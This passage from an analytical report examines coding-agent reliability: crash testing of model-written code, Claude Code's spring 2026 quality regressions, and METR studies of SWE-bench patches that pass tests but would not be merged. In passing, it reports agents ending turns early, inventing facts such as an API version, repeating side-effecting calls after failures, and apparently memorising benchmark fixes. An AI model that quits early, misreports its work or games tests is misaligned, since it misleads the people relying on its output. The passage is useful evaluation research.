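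Parris proposes giving the same coding tasks to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to a version trained further on human feedback. If the further training causes the problem, the trained version should swallow more exceptions. But further training usually changes many things, so a difference would not show that the penalty for crashes caused it. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with rewards that differ only in how they score a visible failure, and then count the hidden failures in new code from each. Neither experiment seems to have a published result.

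### Making calls fail and killing the process

Counting patterns in source code cannot show whether a program recovers from a failure. Fault injection can, because it causes the failure on purpose and checks the result. For a program that changes a database and calls outside services, it works like this:

1. Run the program normally and list every call that changes something outside its own memory, such as a database write or an email. Set aside programs that get the wrong result even when nothing fails.
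2. Replace each outside service with a fake one that keeps its own record. The program's database can't reveal a second email if the program forgot that it had sent the first.
3. Make one call fail per run. In one version the fake service returns an error without doing anything, and in another it does the work and loses the reply. Check that the program neither reports a false success nor loses or repeats anything.
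4. In separate runs, kill the process just before each call and once after the last one, so that no error handler gets a chance to run.
5. Start the program again with the same input, as an operator would, and compare the database and the fake services' records with the correct result.

A program with n such calls needs n runs for plain errors, n for lost replies and n + 1 for kills. That makes 3n + 1 in total, or 13 for four calls. Calls in a loop would need more runs, so a tester might try only the first, middle and last iterations.

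The timing of the kills matters most around outside effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses five kill points, ranging from before the work starts to after it is complete. The difficult ones fall between an outside effect and the program's record of it, like the crash just after the card charge in the shop example.

A program can also avoid repeating an action after a crash but be unable to tell whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults into a system that carries out actions for an agent, such as updating a support ticket. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each simpler version of the system repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never did. Xu then switched off the step in which the full version checks the target after a restart to find out what happened. The system still produced no duplicates,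 but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. A test that only counted duplicates would have missed this failure.

### What happened when researchers crashed 9,100 programs

In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) apply this kind of crash test to code written by language models. They gave ten models 24 everyday backend tasks, such as refunding an order, importing customers and sending queued emails. The basic requests never mentioned crashes. The harness stopped each working solution just before each write, file change or email, reran it, and inspected what was left. This took 202,401 runs.

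Some solutions built a supposedly unique key from the clock, so they looked safe when re-run within the same second but not when re-run later. To keep this from distorting the test, the researchers fixed the starting time and placed every re-run ten simulated minutes later. They also checked the harness against 58 reference solutions with known behaviour.

With the basic request, 85% of the solutions worked when nothing went wrong. In 39% of those, a crash could leave an update half-finished, for instance with the customer credited but the order still marked "paid". That share was 8% for tasks that used only a database, 60% for tasks that combined a database with an outside effect such as an email, and 68% for tasks that used only files.

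The 8% figure makes the code look more reliable than it would be in many applications. By default, Python's `sqlite3` library opens a transaction before the first write, so a crash undoes the unfinished work. Many applications instead use autocommit mode, which saves each write at once. For example, a refund function might add 50 to a customer's credit, then crash before marking the order as refunded. In the default mode, the crash undoes the credit and the re-run grants it once, but in autocommit mode the first 50 stays and the re-run adds another 50.

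Mahmud and colleagues ran every database solution in both the default mode and autocommit mode. Of the solutions that never left the database half-updated after a crash in the default mode, 54% failed in autocommit mode. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because some of these solutions use a `with conn:` block, which looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode.

The researchers also repeated each request with one added sentence asking that the data stay consistent after a crash and that a re-run be safe. The table separates six smaller code models run on their own hardware from four generally larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5, that they used through an API.

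| Share of working code | Local code models | API models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crash can leave data half-updated | 50% | 26% |
| The same, when the request mentions crashes | 37% | 6% |
| A re-run can repeat finished work | 33% | 18% |
| The same, when the request mentions crashes | 29% | 0.3% |
| Correct after every crash in both modes, basic request | 7% | 33% |

The API models could usually write safe code but often didn't unless asked. With the basic request, Claude Sonnet 5 did best, and 60% of its working code was correct after every crash. Adding the vaguer hint "This code will run in production" helped less than asking directly. It lowered the half-updated share by 9 points for the API models and did not change it for the local models.

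Strong models could also repair unsafe code once they were told it was unsafe. Mahmud and colleagues gave all ten models 265 unsafe solutions, stated the requirement and said that testing had found a violation. The API models fixed at least 85% on the first attempt with only this information. Describing the exact crash that caused the failure raised the average across all ten models by only 3.2 points. The hard part for strong models seems to be noticing that crash safety is needed.

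Error handlers made almost no difference to crash recovery. The harness used two kinds of crash, one that raised an error the program could catch and one that killed the process outright, and only five solutions got different verdicts from the two. Whether a program recovered depended on the order and grouping of its writes, so a scan for swallowed exceptions, such as AIRA's, is unlikely to reveal much about crash recovery.

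The models wrote each solution in a single answer, without tools, tests or a second attempt, so they were not working as coding agents. The percentages also depend on the researchers' chosen mix of database and email jobs. There is no human baseline, and Mahmud and colleagues say that human code may rely on the same library default.

### The missing benchmark for coding agents

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that crashes programs written by full coding agents. An agent might do better than a model that answers once, because it can read how the rest of the codebase handles transactions and can run tests. But an agent that tests its code only in the default mode will get the same misleading pass.

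Existing work with agents mostly injects faults into the agent's own actions, as Xu's study and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) do, rather than into the code it delivers. The two are related because an agent that runs code against live services faces the same retry problem as the programs it writes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, where agents write Python code to operate simulated applications. In 1,897 cases, a block of code failed after at least one call that could already have changed something. The agent rewrote the code and issued those calls again in 70.6% of these cases. Some repeats are harmless, so this percentage does not measure how often repeating the calls caused damage.

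A benchmark for agent-written programs could reuse most of the existing method. The agent would get an ordinary request in a real codebase, with its usual harness and no mention of crashes, and would not learn about the fault injection until it had finished. Human programmers would need to do the same tasks under similar time limits to show whether agents do worse. The benchmark should also report false successes, lost work and repeated work separately, since each needs a different fix.

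Even then, the share of unsafe programs would not be the rate at which customers suffer. A crash does damage only if it lands in the gap between two steps that belong together. The average number of jobs in that gap at a random moment is

jobs per second × length of the gap in seconds.

Suppose a hypothetical job runs 100,000 times in a 30-day month, and each run has a 0.05-second gap during which an abrupt restart causes a failure. On average, 0.0019 jobs are in the gap at any moment, so one abrupt restart a day would cause a failure about every 17 months. If a slow database stretches the gap to ten seconds, the average rises to 0.39 jobs, and each restart causes 200 times as many failures on average. Operators are also more likely to restart a program when its database is slow, so a failure estimate based on normal days would be much too low.

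## Claude Code in spring 2026: a lower default effort and less reading before editing

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users complained that the agent had become less intelligent. Between those dates, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint based on logs in which Claude Code read far fewer files per edit than it had in early February. Most of the fall in reading came before the default changed, so the lower default can't explain most of it.

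### What reasoning effort controls

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its thinking, tool calls and messages to the user all consist of tokens, and each token takes time and computing power. The harness sends an effort level with the request, and the model has learned in training how thoroughly to work at each level.

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the effort level affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it opens, how much it checks and how long it keeps going on a long task before returning to the user. A lower level can therefore produce several shortcuts at once. Anthropic recommends raising the level if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a more capable model if Claude had all the context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. The level doesn't cap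 the number of tokens, so a simple task can finish quickly even at high effort.

### Why one default cannot suit everyone

A vendor has to choose a level for the users who never choose one. Higher effort can cost time on every task, but it saves time only when it prevents a mistake. On average it saves time if

reduction in the chance of a mistake × minutes to repair a mistake > extra minutes per task.

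Suppose high effort adds three minutes per task and lowers the share of tasks with a mistake from 12% to 9%. High effort then saves time overall if the average mistake takes more than 3 / 0.03 = 100 minutes to repair. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the price of tokens and any harm to customers. Someone writing a throwaway script will rarely lose 100 minutes to a mistake, but a team with a bug in production can lose days.

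Anthropic's 23 April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains why the company chose medium effort. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the interface appeared frozen, and it used up more of the user's allowance. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* also points to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity, which gives every vendor a reason to prefer a default that uses less computing.

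### A bug and a word limit

The postmortem traces the complaints to three separate changes. The first was the lower default effort, and the second was a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see on later turns why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

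The third change was a system prompt instruction, in place from 16 to 20 April, that told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make Opus 4.7 less verbose, although it says the verbosity makes the model smarter on hard problems. When Anthropic later tested the prompt with lines removed one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

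It is hard to know how reliable the 3% drop is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. The more it ran, the more likely one of them was to fall by chance, though the drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for the lower default or the bug, so the postmortem doesn't show which of the three did the most damage.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the damage

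Anthropic detected a loss from the lower default in its tests and judged it small enough to accept, but its users disagreed. An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on a few long, difficult ones, and the people who do such work are probably the most likely to complain. This explanation is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published results by type of task.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, and few tests wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. One of them changed how the program displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later reran its code-review tool on the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found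 the bug when given access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

For the word limit, several weeks of testing showed no regression because the set of evaluations was too narrow. A loss of that size is also easy to miss for statistical reasons. Suppose the true solve rates are 80% without the instruction and 77% with it, and each version attempts 500 tasks once. The standard error of the difference is

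√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

so a real loss of three points would often look like noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, because a hard task tends to be hard for both.

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, gradual rollouts and more staff on the public version of the product.

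### Most users kept the lower default

Anthropic announced the change to medium effort in a dialog. After the first complaints, it added startup notices and an effort selector, yet most users stayed on medium. The company doesn't say what share stayed or why. Some were surely happy with faster answers, and others may never have connected worse results with the setting. One user wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that he hadn't known about the new default until output quality collapsed, and that he then spent perhaps a day on repairs.

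Staying on a default is therefore weak evidence that it suits the user. Anthropic advises using the default for most tasks, so someone who read the documentation carefully would also have left the setting alone. When a vendor lowers the default, most of the code its users receive has less effort behind it.

### Laurenzo's complaint and the read-to-edit ratio

Laurenzo filed her complaint on 2 April as issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it under his GitHub name as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The data come from 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, recorded between 30 January and 1 April in four projects. Much of the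 work was systems programming, such as writing drivers for graphics chips.

Claude Code has separate tools for reading a file and for editing one. The published percentages imply that the headline measure is simply

read-to-edit ratio = calls to the Read tool / calls to the Edit tool.

In the baseline period, 30 January to 12 February, reads made up 46.5% of all tool calls and edits 7.1%, or about 6.6 reads per edit. Between 8 and 23 March, reads made up 31.0% and edits 15.4%, or 2.0 reads per edit. A broader ratio of research calls to changes fell by a similar factor, from 8.7 to 2.8, so a switch from opening files to searching them doesn't explain the drop in reads per edit.

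The analysis overstates this as a 70% reduction in research before making changes. The ratio of reads to edits fell mainly because edits increased. As a share of tool calls, reads fell by a third while edits more than doubled. If the share of edits had stayed at 7.1%, the ratio would have fallen only to 4.4. An agent that reads six files and makes one edit has a ratio of 6. If it splits the same change into three edits, the ratio is 2, although it has done just as much research.

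In Vanik's logs, the share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the baseline to 24.2% between 13 February and 7 March, and then to 33.7%. As a result, Vanik writes, the agent inserted new declarations between a function and the comment that explained it, or duplicated logic from elsewhere in the file. User interruptions also rose, from 0.9 per thousand tool calls in the baseline to 5.9 between 8 and 23 March. But Vanik already suspected a decline when he judged the work, and a suspicious user may interrupt sooner.

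### How solid are the figures?

The baseline covers only two weeks, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs. It contains about 1,160 edits, calculated from the 72 edits without a recent read, which were 6.2% of the total. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for 8 to 23 March. With so few baseline edits, one unusual project in early February could have skewed the comparison.

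The team's way of working also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two subsystems. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The agents had also added 191,000 lines of code in a single weekend. In the Hacker News thread about the complaint, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter suggested that so much hastily written code might have become hard for any agent to maintain. Another pointed to a public performance tracker that showed no decline.

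The analysis lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally triggers at least one request and often dozens, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count. This undermines the claimed 80-fold rise in requests in March, which Vanik attributes partly to wasted work. Claude wrote the report, and it seems that nobody checked all of its figures.

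TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) repeats one of the most quoted and weakest figures, a rise in "stop-hook violations" from zero to around ten a day. A stop hook is a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn, and this one blocked the agent if its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point". The count before 8 March was zero, but Vanik had added each phrase after an incident in which the agent used it, so the zero can't show that the problem never happened before then.

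### A decline that started too early

Here are the weekly ratios next to the dates of the known changes to Claude Code:

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes in that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, 9 February |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort cut to medium, 4 March |
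| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that discards reasoning, 26 March |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

Excluding the first row, which covers only three days, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 1.6 by the end of the logs. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by the last week of February, before Anthropic changed the default. The bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the 25-word limit came two weeks after they end. The symptoms in the complaint align closely with the three causes in the postmortem, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says, but the dates mostly don't.

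Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, suggested adaptive thinking as a cause, which fits the dates better. Adaptive thinking came with Opus 4.6 and lets the model decide how long to think at each step. He dates that change to 9 February, a week before the sharpest fall. If the team that kept the logs moved to Opus 4.6 on the same day, the data for ten of the 14 baseline days came from an older model. The fall in reading could then come from the new model, from adaptive thinking or from that team's next project, and the logs aren't enough to separate these causes.

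In the complaint, Vanik also linked the fall in quality to Anthropic's decision in early March to start hiding Claude's thinking from users. Cherny replied that only the display had changed, and that an analysis of stored transcripts might mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. Hidden thinking can't explain the change in February, when all thinking was still visible. Vanik estimates that the median block of thinking shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. But the median per block also falls when a model thinks more often in shorter bursts, so it doesn't show that the total amount of thinking fell.

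In the Hacker News thread, the report's author says he ran Claude Code at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. He doesn't say when he chose those settings, but if he used them throughout, neither the lower default nor adaptive thinking can explain his results. His theory is that Anthropic quietly limited thinking when its servers were busy. His data give that mixed support at best, because after 8 March the estimated thinking was shorter in the evening and at night than during American working hours. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

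A later exchange supports the suspicion about adaptive thinking. Another user sent in five bad sessions, and Cherny found that all of them had run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number for Stripe's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user chose these sessions because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem was. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. Afterward, one person reported a huge improvement and another reported the same poor results. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

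The postmortem is good evidence that a product change can make an agent worse without any change to the model, and that the vendor may take weeks to notice. Laurenzo's complaint is reasonable evidence that one team's agent worked differently in March than in early February, but weak evidence that the lower default caused the change.

### Does more reading lead to better code?

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break things it hasn't seen, so reading first should help, but it is unclear how much. Mehtiyev and Assunção found only a correlation between a later first edit and a higher solve rate. A high ratio of reads to edits can also be a bad sign, because an agent that is stuck may open file after file.

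Experiments with the effort setting are stronger evidence, since the model and the tasks can stay the same. In Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison, Opus 4.8 looked over its files after the last edit far more often at higher effort, which shows that the setting changes how an agent works. Anthropic's *Model configuration* reports that in the company's tests of two newer models, Claude tried more edge cases and verified more of its work at higher levels, but it gives no numbers. It also warns that the highest level may bring diminishing returns and is prone to overthinking, so accuracy doesn't necessarily keep rising with effort.

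Even a precise curve of accuracy against effort wouldn't settle the question about reading. Raising the effort changes thinking, reading and testing together, and any of them could be responsible for a better result. No published experiment seems to change only the reading. One could work like this:

1. Give the same model the same tasks at the same effort level in three groups.
2. Leave the first group alone.
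3. In the second, have the harness reject any edit until the agent has read the target file, the code that calls it and its tests.
4. In the third, require the same amount of reading from unrelated files in the project, to separate the value of the information from the effect of a delay or a longer conversation.
5. Grade all three groups with hidden tests, including tests for regressions, and record the time and tokens used.

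If only the second group did better, relevant reading would be the cause of the improvement. The answer probably depends on the codebase. In a small project, the agent may already have seen everything that matters, but in a large one with unwritten conventions, it will often miss something.

Existing logs could provide a first answer with less effort. A team could take edits to the same kinds of files within the same week, split them by whether the agent had read the file first, and count how many in each group someone had to undo or repair. Agents may skip reading mainly when a change looks easy, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit of reading. It would still be more informative than an average ratio because it would link skipped reading to later corrections.

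### Default effort in Claude Code and Codex

After the reversal in April, Anthropic set the default effort to "xhigh", one level above high, for Opus 4.7 and to high for its other models. It launched Opus 4.8 at high effort in May (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2026, Opus 5.5 was the default model in Claude Code on most plans, and it defaulted to medium effort.

That doesn't mean Anthropic has repeated its March decision, because level names aren't comparable between models, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding. The documentation includes no independent check of that claim, which concerns performance on evaluations, and in spring evaluations didn't show what users noticed. The documentation recommends high effort for work where verification matters or edge cases are likely.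 Users who saved a higher level in the older, general setting have to choose it again for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex sets the effort to medium, and to high for plan mode, in which the agent works out a plan before it edits. The file doesn't prove that every model in Codex starts at those levels. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers who call the models directly, also gives medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. According to the guide, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, tends to test thoroughly before finishing a coding task. This can be more testing than a small change needs, so OpenAI supplies an instruction for the model to test less.

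## Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Most benchmarks for coding agents grade a patch by running hidden tests on it. Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, also care about how the code is written, documented and tested. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintainers accepted just under 40% of the AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, compared with 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

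### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Both of those comparisons use the benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (PRs) from 12 popular Python projects and kept merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the PR, and kept only the 2,294 tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

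The agent gets the issue text and the codebase from before the fix. The grading program applies the agent's patch, then runs the tests for the fix and a median of 51 others that check for regressions. Every test has to pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix therefore scores the same as no patch. In 60% of the tasks, only one test checks the requested change.

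In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

An agent can get full marks without writing tests, updating the documentation or following the project's conventions. It can also duplicate existing functions or make unnecessary edits, a fault that Goel and colleagues study. Jimenez and colleagues warned in their original paper that passing tests was not enough, because generated code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

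Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, gives an example of working code that an experienced programmer would reject. He asked an agent to add support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to a Mac application. An access token is optional in requests to GitLab, but the agent wrote functions that required one. When the compiler complained, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The code worked and would probably pass a test of the feature, but the application now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every later programmer would have to know about both. The proper fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration to mark the token as optional.

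### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic grading with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks took the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the human author's tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

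The reviewers checked each patch for five kinds of problem. Two of the tasks didn't need documentation.

| Problem | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 | 8 |
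| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Inadequate tests were the most common problem, but the agent's instructions may explain part of it. The agent was instructed to test its solution and include its testing scripts in the PR, but not explicitly to add permanent tests to the project's suite. The instructions don't explain the formatting errors, because they included running the project's style checks.

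The reviewers estimated that the four patches that passed the tests would each take at least 15 minutes to repair. The average was 26 minutes, about a third of the average time the human developers had spent on a task. For all 15 patches, the average estimate was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough because the reviewers were not the original authors and judged each patch by comparing it with the human version.

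One of the 15-minute repairs was to a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's code passed all 26 of the human author's tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. However, the agent did not use the project's existing function for counting characters, added redundant type checks, and did not write adequate tests or documentation.

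The study is too small to show how often patches that pass the tests are mergeable. Even if half of them were mergeable, a sample of four would all fail review about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the patches, and they didn't grade the human versions on the same five points, so the study has no human baseline. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software projects.

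### Maintainers review 296 patches

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks. The published counts suggest that 265 of these had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written which patch.

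METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. It then adjusted for the fact that maintainers reject some human patches too:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their unadjusted merge rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted ones. Those gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 39% of those. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so they accepted the passing AI patches about 57% as often (0.39 / 0.68). METR says that roughly half of the passing AI patches were not mergeable even after this adjustment.

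Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons varied between models. Claude Opus 4 produced far more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but most of the increase was in patches that maintainers rejected for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

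The agents had not been asked to include proper tests, and METR told the maintainers not to count missing tests against a patch. The merge rate would probably have been lower if missing tests had counted, given that all four passing patches in the 2025 review had inadequate tests.

The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, though METR didn't ask them how long repairs would take. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80% mergeable as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Patches that were nearly mergeable therefore explain only about a third of the gap.

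### How much weight the human baseline can bear

Maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Many of these rejections were probably over details on which reviewers differ, since they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average. The maintainers also had no automated checks to rely on, because METR had uploaded old versions of the projects.

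The baseline is imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't account for this uncertainty. The adjusted share of passing AI patches that maintainers would reject is 29% if the baseline is 55%, and 52% if it is 81%.

The comparison also favours the human patches because they are final versions, while the agents submitted once and had no chance to respond to review comments. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that most Claude Code PRs in live projects get merged, but nearly half of those only after human revision. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that the agents are incapable of mergeable work.

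Four maintainers reviewed the patches, which is too few to tell whether a larger gap reflects a stricter reviewer or a more demanding project. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, which had only one reviewer. None of the maintainers came from Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, according to a count by the programmer Simon Willison.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR left out GPT-5, the one model that had not led the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

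### What is known about newer models

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with models from mid-2026 or later.

The nearest substitute for review by maintainers is review by language models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results for a Snorkel AI benchmark that first tests how the code behaves and then grades its quality. Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of the 95 tasks, but only 34.7% of its attempts met the quality standard. If all the attempts that met the quality standard had also passed the behaviour tests, the judges rejected 26 of 59 working patches, or 44%. That is close to METR's adjusted figure of 43%, but probably by coincidence, since the tasks, standards and judges all differ.

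Ehrenberg says the judges' scores agree with those of expert human annotators. However, he gives no score for human patches, so readers cannot tell how many good patches the judges would reject. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met the full standard on 33 tasks. Only 13 tasks were common to all three models, and at least one model met the standard on 55. When one agent fails a task on quality, another model may therefore be able to do it cleanly.

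### Tests that reject correct patches

Automatic grading can also reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), they found flaws that could make a correct solution fail. The tests for 49 problems required details of the code that the description didn't specify. For another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

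In one problem, the issue is a request for an existing diagram tool to support Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another problem, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the original PR fixed three, and the tests check all three.

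The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 problems it represents are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. That share is already well above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated.

The audit also makes the latest scores look suspicious. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It therefore failed at most 15 problems and passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. A model might guess some of the missing names from the project's conventions, but memorization is another likely explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or details of some tasks, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

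These errors could in principle cancel out the ones that METR found. The share of patches worth merging is

share worth merging = s × a + (1 − s) × b,

where s is the share that passes the tests, a is the share of passing patches that maintainers accept, and b is the share of failing patches that they would accept. From METR's results, s is about 0.58 and a about 0.39. Maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks in the sample of failing patches, so b is about 0.04 and the total is 24%. The sample was small and not random. If b were 0.19, the top of its 95% confidence interval, the total would be 31%, still far below the 58% that the tests suggest. METR's result fits with OpenAI's because an agent can write a wrong patch for a problem whose tests are also flawed.

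OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and in it OpenAI withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are overly strict, but the engineers who reviewed the tasks also found that 9.4% had tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass.

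### What a manual review should score

Reviewers need a shared list of things to check, or two of them will reject the same patch for unrelated reasons. METR's two lists cover most of what matters. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 open-source developers define "mergeable" for their own projects. Its criteria include keeping a change within its scope. Cognition makes the agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure agents. Neither METR nor Cognition lists failure handling separately, although a reviewer who looks only at the requested behaviour can easily miss it.

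| Item | Question for the reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Does the patch do everything the task asks, including for inputs that the hidden tests don't try? |
| Other code | Does it break anything outside the task? |
| Failure paths | What happens if an input is bad, a call fails or the process dies midway? |
| Tests | Would the tests in the patch fail if the new code were wrong? |
| Documentation | Can a user or later programmer find out what changed? |
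| Scope | Does every edit serve the task? |
| Fit | Does the code reuse existing functions and follow the project's conventions? |

For each problem, the reviewer should record how serious it is and how many minutes it would take to fix. METR's 2025 review scored each item zero or one and required a perfect score, so a patch that needed 15 minutes of work and one that needed a rewrite both failed. Someone should also time the repair of a random sample of the patches, since reviewers' estimates may be far off. The reviewer should decide separately whether to merge the patch, because a missing page of documentation may be acceptable in one project and not in another. An automatic checker can handle formatting.

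### How to keep reviewers blind to authorship

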